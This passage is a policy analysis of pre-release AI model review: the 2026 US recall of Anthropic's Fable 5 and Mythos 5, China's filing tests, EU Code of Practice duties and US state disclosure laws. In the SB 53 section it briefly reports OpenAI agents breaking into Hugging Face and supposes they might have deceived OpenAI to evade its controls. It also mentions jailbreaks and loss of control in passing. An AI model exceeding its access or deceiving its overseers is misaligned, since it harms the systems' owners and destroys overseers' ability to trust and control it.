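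On 26 June, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for selected organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the shutdown began, and Anthropic restored access to both models the next day. In return, Anthropic added a filter against the Amazon researchers' technique, and CAISI tested the filter before launch, according to the email-security company Paubox. Fable now passes some requests to an older, weaker model, and users soon complained that it blocked basic biology questions and routine coding tasks.

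Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". According to Bove (2026), he also said the aim was to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, a much vaguer test than whether a jailbreak still worked. The word "approve" is hard to reconcile with the assurance four weeks earlier that the government was not creating a licence.

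Foreign customers lost access without any say in the decision. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that allied governments had been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems. On 5 June, Trump had issued a memorandum meant to ensure that no company could disable an AI system that American forces depended on. A week later, his administration made Anthropic cut off access to Mythos, even though allies relied on it. The French presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau warned that a country relying on foreign technology could be "unplugged overnight".

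### The staged release of GPT-5.6

Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. The restricted stage lasted two weeks, according to De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), and OpenAI released the model more widely in July. *Fable's Return and Fallout* calls the restricted stage "government-mandated", but Sobhan describes a request. De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, found no legal basis for the process used over the summer, only government pressure.

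| Model | What the government did | Power it used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Refused to let Anthropic add companies | None known | Anthropic complied |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Barred all foreign nationals | Export controls | Anthropic withdrew both models for 18 or 19 days |
| GPT-5.6 | Asked OpenAI to start with vetted partners | None known | Wider release after two weeks |

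### The unpublished framework

On 3 August, just after the 60 days ran out, an official confirmed that the administration had finished the framework and would discuss it with companies the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The official gave no details. De Mooy wrote two days later that the White House intended to keep the framework secret. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and who had seen it.

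Conner also asked whether the framework prevented developers from sharing models with other governments. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Fable's safeguards before launch, so such a ban would remove a government tester that does not answer to the White House.

CAISI became less prominent and less independent. In late September Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In November, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reported that the center had no permanent director. Two former officials said that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The article put the center's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's and less than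 the $15 million figure that Sexton gave in August.

The NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center worked with CAISSI and CISA on ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its members also include Vice President JD Vance and Bessent, according to Carter (2026) in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

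The review was still voluntary in mid-November. On 3 December the administration met the signatories of the White House Accord, a separate voluntary agreement, to set dates for internal controls and outside audits, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

### How a voluntary review can work as a licence

The Foundation for American Innovation's think-tank essay *What Should Be Done* (26 June 2026) argues that the order in practice created an involuntary approval system, citing the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Developers may have felt unable to refuse a review, but the government already had this influence. The White House had blocked the expansion of Mythos Preview before Trump signed the order, and the power to control exports was older still. The order added a regular procedure through which officials could make requests.

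A company might agree to such a request to reduce the risk of a forced withdrawal later. Suppose a month's delay would cost a developer $150 million in lost sales, and a forced withdrawal after launch would cost it $600 million. If the developer thinks refusing a review raises the chance of withdrawal by 10 percentage points, refusing costs it $60 million on average. That is less than the cost of the delay, so it launches at once. Suppose the government then forces a rival to withdraw a model, and the developer raises its estimate to 40 percentage points. Refusing now costs $240 million on average, so the developer accepts the delay, even though the law has not changed.

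The threat works best against a model that stays on the developer's computers. To stop a developer from publishing a model's weights, officials would have to learn of the release and act beforehand, and a voluntary review doesn't guarantee that they would hear about it. The government also has less influence over a foreign company with few American customers.

A true licence would also protect the developer. A drug company with FDA approval knows that it may sell the drug and that the agency must follow a procedure to withdraw that approval. The 2026 arrangement can delay a developer without giving it this assurance. Anthropic said that the American government, the British institute and private testers had worked with it in the weeks before Fable's launch and had spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards. The government nevertheless forced Anthropic to withdraw the model three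 days after release. If cooperating protects developers so little, they have less reason to submit models for safety testing and more reason to stay on good terms with the administration in power.

### Who learns about the risks

The review narrows the information gap between developers and the government. Officials can test a model before its release, and they may know things the developer does not, such as which weaknesses in military networks remain unrepaired. The order also lets them share their assessments with developers where appropriate.

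But officials with access to a model still learn only part of what its developer knows. The order does not call for training records, the results of the developer's own tests, or a version of the model without safeguards. An evaluator who spends 30 days on a finished product may still miss a failure that the developer's staff saw months earlier. Testing methods have gaps too. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted in the AP article, gives the example of an agent that books a flight. A test that checks only whether the booking is correct will miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way.

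The gap between what the government and the public know about AI models has widened. CAISI used to publish reports on the models it tested, but according to De Mooy, the administration reportedly told it to stop a few days after Trump signed the order. In November, AP found that CAISI was still not publishing research. AP contrasts this with car safety, where government researchers crash-test cars and publish results that buyers can use to compare them. CAISI publishes no equivalent for a hospital choosing between two AI models.

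The review also creates a gap between organisations with early access and those without it. De Mooy wrote in August that about 100 organisations had access, and that the government had not published its criteria for choosing them. Suppose a large bank receives a model three weeks before release and uses it to find and repair 50 flaws in its software. If it doesn't share what it found, a small bank using the same software may still have those flaws when criminals get the model. The order provides for a clearinghouse to coordinate such repairs, though companies join voluntarily.

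### The case for secrecy and speed

De Mooy and thezvi both accept that a security review before release is reasonable in principle, and thezvi thinks defenders urgently need a head start on attackers. There are also good reasons to keep parts of the review secret. If the NSA published its test questions, developers could train models to pass or fail them, and foreign governments would learn which attacks American officials feared most. If the agency announced that a model could break into a common type of controller in water plants, attackers would know what to try before the plants could fix it.

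Private testers cannot fully replace the government in this work. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, has argued that they lack the capacity and the security clearances, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Some people told AP that CAISSI might gain influence and money if it moved closer to the president.

The need for speed justifies ordering a shutdown before the company can appeal, but it does not justify denying an appeal altogether. A working jailbreak can spread online within hours, and if it lets anyone use a model to attack hospitals, officials cannot wait three weeks for a hearing. But they could order a temporary shutdown on Friday night and give their reasons to the company and a judge the following week.

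The government can keep its tests secret without keeping the rest of the review secret. De Mooy points out that officials have long published which encryption strengths and computer speeds export controls cover, while keeping their assessment methods classified. An attacker would learn little from knowing how long a review may last or how a hospital can apply for early access.

### Missing rules and proposed repairs

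A developer cannot tell on its own whether its model is covered, because the threshold is secret. De Mooy wants the government to state publicly which capabilities trigger a review and what evidence it needs. The government could also publish a simple screen, such as a limit on the computing power used in training. A company that exceeded the limit would know to contact the government, and the secret tests would then determine whether its model was covered. De Mooy warns that computing power is a poor measure of danger, because companies can stay just below the limit and cheap additional training can make a model much more capable. She would add direct tests of dangerous capabilities and checks for important changes after the main training run.

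It is also unclear when the 30 days start, whether officials can extend them, or what happens when they run out. De Mooy proposes a maximum period, after which the developer could release the model unless the government cites a specific legal power to stop it. Each review would end in one of five ways: release, release with conditions, limited release, a delay of fixed length, or a restriction under a named law. Officials would have to explain the decision in writing.

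De Mooy's deadline, like the one in OpenAI's blueprint, could allow the release of a dangerous model if the agency was short of staff. A bill that Gottheimer introduced in November with Mike Lawler, a Republican, takes a similar approach. According to MeriTalk, the NSA would have to review covered models for biological, chemical and radiological risks as well as cyber ones. It would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations but could release the model if the government missed the deadline. They would also have to hand over information about training, safety tests and release plans, which would narrow the information gap further than the order does.

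Another difficulty is that the NSA's Director has a leading part in setting the standard and then decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody outside the process can catch mistakes. If a model scored low because the testing software kept crashing, the agency would conclude that the model was harmless, and no independent team would repeat the test.

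The federation proposes using research centres that the government funds but does not run, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Several have secure facilities and cybersecurity experience, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. The centres would assess the models, and government agencies would make the final decision. This division of work would make technical errors easier to catch, but it would do less to prevent political pressure, because the centres depend on Defense Department contracts. The extra step would also use up part of a 30-day review.

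The federation wants NIST to publish criteria for early access that are based on what an organisation does. A rural water company could then qualify because it supplies drinking water, even if it had no lobbyist in Washington.

De Mooy also wants developers to have the right to appeal to a different government authority and to receive written reasons, from which officials could remove only narrowly defined secrets. In June Anthropic had to negotiate with the department that had restricted its models. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official who oversaw export controls, welcomed the outcome but criticised it as "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". An appeal would let a developer contest the evidence without having to offer the government something in return.

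De Mooy suggests that the government publish annual figures on how many models it has reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. She would also require a prompt public announcement whenever a review led to a restriction. These disclosures would not reveal how the NSA tests a model. If officials failed to report, they would have to notify Congress or an inspector general, and repeated failures would make the programme expire unless Congress renewed it.

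Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who heads a research centre at Georgetown University, doubts that public release is the right time for the main check. Companies lose money every day that a launch is delayed, so she expects testers to face pressure to hurry. An unreleased model can also do harm if staff misuse it or someone steals it. She suggests assessing the most capable models inside each company about every three months. A model that finished training in January and launched in July would go through about two assessments before release, neither of them tied to the launch date. This would require an agency with permanent staff and regular access to every leading developer, and CAISI is currently too small to do it.

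## China's filing requirement for generative AI services

Chinese regulators examine chatbots, image generators and similar services before companies offer them to the public. Chinese law calls this procedure a "filing", but a company may not launch a service until it has completed it. Similarly, the American review in 2026 was officially voluntary but sometimes compulsory in practice.

### What the 2023 rules require and exempt

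The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, and six other government bodies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in July 2023, and they took effect that August (English text in AGORA, 2023). Article 17 requires providers of generative AI services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms. The Measures don't define the quoted phrase, but regulators apply it to every AI service open to the public, according to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026).

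The Measures exempt companies, universities and other organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A bank can therefore give its staff an AI assistant without filing it, and a developer can train a model of any size for internal use. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the CAC can have it blocked.

Companies may face three different procedures:

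| Procedure | Who must complete it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing | Providers of recommendation systems and generative AI | Mostly a formality |
| Generative AI filing | Providers that run their own model, or their own copy of someone else's | Documents and official testing |
| Registration | Providers whose app calls an already filed model over the internet | A lighter local check |

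### From application to approval

For the full generative AI filing, a company submits a security self-assessment, its user agreement, its rules for the workers who label training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also gives the provincial regulator test accounts. For *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers about the process in 2024. They said officials would test a model and send the company away to retrain it, sometimes repeatedly. Some said the CAC had hired outside agencies to run the tests. The lawyers disagreed about whether provincial offices did their own testing or only forwarded the documents.

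The application then goes to the national level. In 2025, for example, the city of Beijing recommended Mercedes-Benz's virtual assistant for filing, and several national authorities reviewed and approved it, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025).

A national standard in force since November 2025 sets out how to assess a service. Pi and her co-authors describe it as the de facto benchmark for filing. According to the translation in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a company must first sample each source of training data and reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". The main numerical tests come later:

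| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

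The last test stops a developer from passing by making its model refuse all sensitive questions. The test's questions must cover subjects such as China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so the model has to discuss them in an acceptable way.

The pass marks apply to average scores, so a model can pass while failing every question on one subject. The standard lists 31 types of risk and requires a bank of at least 2,000 risky questions, with at least 50 on promoting terrorism or extremism. If a company wrote only the minimum, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of those 50. A model that failed all 25 and passed everything else would score 97.5%, well above the 90% pass mark. Averaging may be tolerable for mildly offensive answers, but it would be a poor way to test for a danger that could kill many people in a single incident.

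Companies write their own question banks, and the standard recommends using risky questions to improve models during training. A high score may therefore only mean that a model has learned familiar wording. Outsiders can at least see how the tests work, whereas the American benchmarks are secret. Fudan University and a state standards institute have published a set of test questions, which *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China AI Generated Content Regulations* (2026) cites.

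Chinese developers helped to write the standard they must meet to launch their services. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek are among the drafting organisations, alongside universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

### Filings, delays and sanctions

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the full filing and 955 applications had completed registration, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). At the end of 2025, 748 services had completed the full filing, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). These figures are not counts of models or companies, as ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) notes.

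The CAC doesn't publish how long applications take. Tech Jacks Solutions, a commercial adviser, estimates three to six months for a full filing and two to three for registration. In 2024, an employee of a Hangzhou AI company told the Financial Times that testing had taken months, The Decoder reported. The company failed at first for reasons that were "not very clear", according to a version of the interview in Eulerpool's *China Tightens AI Supervision with Stricter Censorship Regulations*.

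Apple waited much longer, about a year and a half for iPhones. It began submitting parts of its Apple Intelligence system in early 2025, and China suspended the review that June, according to Sostav's *Apple получила разрешение на запуск Apple Intelligence на iPhone в Китае*. China approved the system for iPhones in July 2026. Registration for tablets and laptops followed in November, with a launch planned for December, according to *Apple Intelligence AI service registers with Chinese regulator* (2026). Apple had to replace the Western models it uses elsewhere with Chinese technology, so its case is a poor guide to how long a Chinese company would wait.

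Nobody outside the government knows how many applications have failed, because the CAC publishes only the successful ones. One of the lawyers told Bit Wise that a company can't really fail, since it can always adjust the model and try again. In May 2024 the Chinese news outlet 36kr estimated that about 45% of the country's 305 models had completed the filing. The rest had not necessarily been refused, since academic institutions had built 60 of the 305 and may never have wanted to offer them to the public.

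Regulators can warn a provider that breaks the Measures or order it to correct the problem, and they can suspend its service if it refuses or the case is serious. Other laws add fines and, in extreme cases, criminal penalties. Some app stores have removed apps that had not complied. In July 2026 the CAC announced that the first stage of an enforcement campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). It is unclear from that total how many of the products lacked a filing.

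### Whether the filing is a licence

The legal text reads more like a duty to notify than a need for approval. The Measures require companies to follow the filing procedure in a 2022 regulation on recommendation algorithms, which lets them file up to ten working days after a service starts. The Measures refer to administrative permits separately, as something other laws may require.

Scholars have disagreed about how the requirement works in practice. Angela Huyue Zhang, citing lawyers, wrote that many companies only had to register their security assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan wrote that regulators treated registration like a licence by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. They may partly have been describing different procedures. An app that uses an already filed model goes through something close to notification, but a company that runs its own model must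 wait while officials test it. Bit Wise found that regulators could keep such a model offline, and Pi and colleagues call the system "pre-market approval".

The full filing is therefore prior approval in practice, though not in name. The difference affects companies because a regulator that never formally refuses an application does not have to give reasons that a company could challenge. Pi and colleagues found no explicit legal basis for the consultations and tests that large models go through. A lawyer told Bit Wise that "practice started first" and that formal law might follow.

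### Effects on Chinese models

The requirement has not prevented rapid growth. China approved more than 40 models in the first six months, according to Zee Business' *China approves over 40 AI models for public use*, and the number of filed services has since grown about thirtyfold. Quality has also improved. Hindustan Times' *Alibaba Qwen and Baidu* describes Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 as a match for Anthropic's Fable 5, though this is a journalist's judgement, not a test result.

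These facts do not show whether the filing requirement helped or hindered Chinese developers, because nobody knows how many models China would have produced without it or how good they would have been. Demand grew at the same time, and more than 700 million people in China were using generative AI by June 2026. Some local governments also pay companies to register. Shenzhen offers up to 1 million yuan (roughly $140,000) per registered algorithm, which may encourage companies to register products they would not otherwise have launched. The figures also leave out companies that gave up because of the rules.

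Researchers could measure delay by comparing the dates on which the same model became available in China and abroad, but this would miss products that companies never built. Bit Wise suggests that some developers may launch overseas first or focus on business customers, whom they can serve with fewer hurdles.

It is also unclear how well the tests achieve their political purpose. In early 2024, The Decoder reported an experiment in which users could still get Chinese models to discuss sensitive topics, though both the models and the tests have changed since then.

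### Which dangers the tests cover

The 31 risks in the standard fall into five groups. Eight concern "socialist core values", including subversion, separatism, terrorism and pornography, and nine concern discrimination. The other 14 cover commercial violations, harm to individuals' rights, and inaccurate or useless answers. The standard requires at least 50 questions on each of the first 17 risks but only 20 on each of the rest, so political and social content makes up about three-quarters of the required minimum.

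The standard's list of 31 risks does not mention cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control of an AI system. Instructions for making a weapon might count as endangering national security or promoting terrorism, but the tests assess whether an answer is acceptable, not how much a model could help an attacker. The standard also requires developers to check their code for vulnerabilities and their models for hidden backdoors. These checks protect the AI service from attack, but do not measure whether the model could be used to attack something else.

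Other Chinese rules from 2025 and 2026 address these dangers more directly. A revision of the Cybersecurity Law directs the state to strengthen AI risk monitoring, assessment and security regulation, according to *Boiling the Frog* (2026). The CAC and two other agencies have also published opinions on AI agents. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes emergency response guidelines for generative AI. It also reports that a government-affiliated institute tested 15 Chinese code-writing models and rated two as high risk. None of these measures appears to make filing conditional on a test for cyber, biological or loss-of-control risks.

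China's filing requirement seems to cover some agents, since *Boiling the Frog* points out that they overlap with generative AI services, which need a filing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that the Chinese regime does not cover agents at all, which seems slightly too strong. But a test built around a model's answers would reveal little about an agent that deletes the wrong files while giving acceptable replies. A general AI law could close some of these gaps. It has been in the government's legislative plan since 2023 but was still not in force in October 2026.

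### What a filing number tells the public

An app that uses generative AI must display the name of the filed model and its filing or registration number. From these, a user can learn which company is responsible and that regulators accepted the service, but not how the model scored, what officials asked the developer to change, or how many attempts it took. The CAC publishes its lists of algorithms as Word documents, with no searchable register.

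A filing number may not identify the version of the model a user is talking to. DeepSeek launched a high-profile model in January 2025, but by November it had only two entries on the separate algorithm list, the first published seven months before that launch. The standard requires companies to reassess important updates themselves, but officials do not necessarily test each one.

Chinese regulators receive far more information than they publish, but Pi and colleagues could not observe how the regulators check it or whether they have enough staff to do so. By contrast, Britain's register of algorithms used by government bodies has detailed, searchable public entries, but no regulator verifies them. One entry, for a police tool that predicts domestic abuse, included a promise to complete an impact assessment before deployment. By 2025 the police had put the tool on hold, but no one had updated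 the entry.

### Downloadable weights

The Interim Measures regulate services and do not mention model weights. A developer that publishes weights and also runs a chatbot must file the chatbot, but it is less clear that publishing weights alone counts as providing a service. The filing duty falls more clearly on companies that use the weights to serve the public. According to *What is China's AIGC Filing?* (Sabio, 2026), a guide from a firm that advises foreign companies, a business that runs or fine-tunes its own copy of a model needs a full filing, while one that calls a filed model over the internet only needs to register.

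Suppose two Chinese travel companies build chatbots on Alibaba's Qwen model. One sends its customers' questions to Alibaba's filed service and registers its app. The other downloads the weights, retrains them on travel guides and runs the result on its own computers, so it must file. The distinction is sensible because retraining can weaken the original safeguards. But a person who downloads the same weights for private use files nothing, and the Measures do not cover a company that serves only customers abroad. The filing requirement lets China check each public service built on a published model but does not control who obtains the weights.

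Phones are a partial exception. A model on a phone also runs outside the developer's computers, so the standard requires users to activate it through official channels. The phone must keep safety logs and update its list of blocked keywords whenever it is online. By July 2026 regulators had approved seven such services, including those of Apple, Samsung and Huawei. These controls work because the manufacturer supplies the software around the model, but someone running downloaded weights on their own computer can leave that software out.

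## Standards and disclosure laws in the European Union and US states

The European Union makes developers send a regulator detailed evidence about their most powerful models, but they can release a model without waiting for an answer. California, New York and Illinois rely more on what developers publish.

### European duties for the most powerful models

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and be built into other companies' products. Since 2 August 2025, a developer offering a new general-purpose model in the EU has had to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, among other duties.

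Developers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs well in advance, so the notice may arrive before the model is finished. The developer can argue that its model is not dangerous enough to qualify, and the Commission can add a model below the threshold.

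The developer must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents. The Act does not specify which tests to run or what result is good enough.

### The Code of Practice

A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. Independent experts drafted it with comments from about 1,000 participants, including developers, academics and campaigners. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses must still show that it complies with the Act in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

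A signatory writes a safety framework and gives an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. For each model, it must consider four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation of people. It must normally bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the signatory cannot find anyone qualified. It then writes a model report that describes the tests and safeguards and explains why the remaining risk is acceptable.

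The AI Office must receive this report by the day of release, but a developer acting in good faith can send an interim version that day and the full report up to 15 business days later. The public may see much less, because signatories need to publish summaries only if doing so helps to assess or reduce the risks.

The Code lets each developer decide how much risk is acceptable, as long as the developer defines and justifies its limits. A comparable food law would require every restaurant to write and follow a hygiene plan, but wouldn't set a maximum fridge temperature. This kind of process standard suits a regulator that knows less than the firms. But two developers could find the same danger in their models, set different limits and both comply.

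### Enforcement after release

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, request access to the source code, and test a model itself or through appointed experts. It can then order the developer to comply with the Act or reduce a serious risk, and it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

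The European system is therefore a quality standard enforced after release. A model can stay on sale even if nobody at the AI Office reads its report, whereas a licensing system would keep it off the market until it was approved. The difference matters most for downloadable weights, which thousands of people may have copied before the full report is due.

The Code is meant to serve until formal technical standards exist. Two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write European standards at the Commission's request, through committees of experts sent by national standards organisations. Once the EU has recognised a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to have met the duties the standard covers. Large companies can spare engineers for years of committee meetings more easily than consumer groups can, so regulated firms are likely to write much of the detail. Because the Commission can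 refuse to recognise a standard, this part of the system resembles supervised self-regulation.

### California's SB 53

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or very costly damage (Ball and Ramakrishnan, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, 2025). A year later he signed SB 53, which kept the safety plan requirement but dropped the duty of care.

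The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Most of its duties apply to "large" developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A start-up with no revenue that trained such a model would have to publish basic facts, such as the model's languages and intended uses, but not its risk assessments.

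A large developer must publish a safety framework that covers ten subjects, including how it identifies dangerous capabilities, uses outside assessors and protects unreleased weights. Before or when it releases a model, it must publish a report summarising its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property. The developer may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and keep the original for five years.

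The state's Office of Emergency Services receives two kinds of confidential report. One, normally sent every three months, summarises the risks from models that the developer uses internally. The other describes critical safety incidents, which any frontier developer must report within 15 days of discovery. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

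The definition of a critical incident is narrow. A theft of model weights or a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Apparently nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but the break-in would still have counted if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue for months about whether an incident meets that test, but the deadline for reporting it is 15 days.

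SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. Their employer may not punish them for telling the state's Attorney General about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. If an employee shows that telling the Attorney General contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This protection could matter as much as the published reports, because staff know details such as how long testing took.

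Under SB 53, a developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law therefore makes the framework legally binding, but the developer can still change it, and has 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it. A developer whose framework forbade a release could apparently amend the framework, release the model the next day and explain the amendment a few weeks later. The release report would be due by the day of release, so an attentive reader might notice the change sooner.

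### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the first version of its RAISE Act in June 2025. It would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm and, according to a December 2025 summary on Mondaq, required an annual independent audit. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, after agreeing with the legislature to change it. She objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

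The final version, which she signed in March 2026, drops the audit and the ban on risky releases. It requires the same safety frameworks and release reports as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will enforce the Act from 1 January 2027. The office can also write rules, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so the duties may become more detailed without another vote by the legislature.

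Illinois restored the audit requirement with SB 315, which passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The resulting law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, copies most of California's text but also requires each large developer to hire an outside auditor every year from 1 January 2028. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and its fee may not depend on its findings. It can see the unredacted documents, though the developer may require it to read them on the premises and take no copies. The developer must publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

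The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, including its own framework. If a framework promises two days of testing for biological risks and the auditor confirms that testers worked for two days, the developer passes, even if a competent test would take two months. The audit would, however, catch a developer that promised two months of testing and stopped after two days. Under California's law, such a breach would come to light only through whistleblowers or by chance. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, describes this move from self-reporting to outside verification as a possible next phase of AI regulation.

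From 2027, Illinois law will require large developers to file a disclosure statement and pay a fee to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. Although this requirement resembles a licence, it is closer to registration than to a safety check because the statement mainly identifies the company, its offices and its owners.

| | European Union | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
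| Models covered | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations; the Commission can add others | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations |
| Developers with the fullest duties | Any offering a covered model in the EU | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| What the public sees | Training-data summary; risk summaries where useful | Framework and release report | Framework and release report | The same, plus redacted audits |
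| What officials receive | Unredacted framework and model report | Incident reports and internal-use summaries | Incident reports, internal-use summaries and ownership statement | Incident reports, internal-use summaries and ownership statement |
| Usual deadline for incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
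| Power to stop a release | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | None in the law | None in the law | None on safety grounds |

The penalties differ far more than the disclosure requirements. The European Union could fine a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion up to $600 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three state laws have effectively become a national standard because developers are unlikely to build separate models for each state. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts but notes that the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI.

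### Models below the threshold

Ball and Ramakrishnan, like De Mooy, consider computing power a poor guide to danger. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that performs better when it has more time to work on a question, and o1-mini, a much smaller version. o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although its training almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A threshold based only on training excludes the computing power a model uses while answering.

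Counting the computing power used to train a model is also difficult. SB 53 includes later fine-tuning, but Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should also include failed training runs or the computing power used to produce artificial training data. Two states with identical thresholds could answer these questions differently.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead base coverage on characteristics of the company, such as its annual spending on AI research. The $500 million revenue test in the state laws does this only in part, because it applies only to companies that have already trained a model above the threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, but the legislature would have to adopt them. The Commission can react faster because it can designate an individual model.

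### Restaurant hygiene grades

The best-known evidence that disclosure can improve safety comes from restaurants. In 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants grade cards to display, with an A for a hygiene score of at least 90 out of 100, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79. Conditions were nearly ideal for disclosure because government inspectors did the checking, anyone could understand the grades, and customers who saw a C could easily eat elsewhere.

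In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie found that hygiene scores rose after Los Angeles County required restaurants to display hygiene grade cards, and that restaurants' revenue became more sensitive to their hygiene. Comparing Los Angeles with the rest of California, they estimated that the cards had reduced hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20%. The requirement became a standard example of a cheap rule that saves people from harm.

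Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined the result in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, using more hospital data and separate records of reported illnesses, and did not find that the cards had reduced admissions. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California shortly before Los Angeles introduced the cards. If an outbreak raises admissions from 1,000 a year to 1,250 and then ends, admissions fall by 20% even without restaurant grading. The same method also produced an "effect" in other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading.

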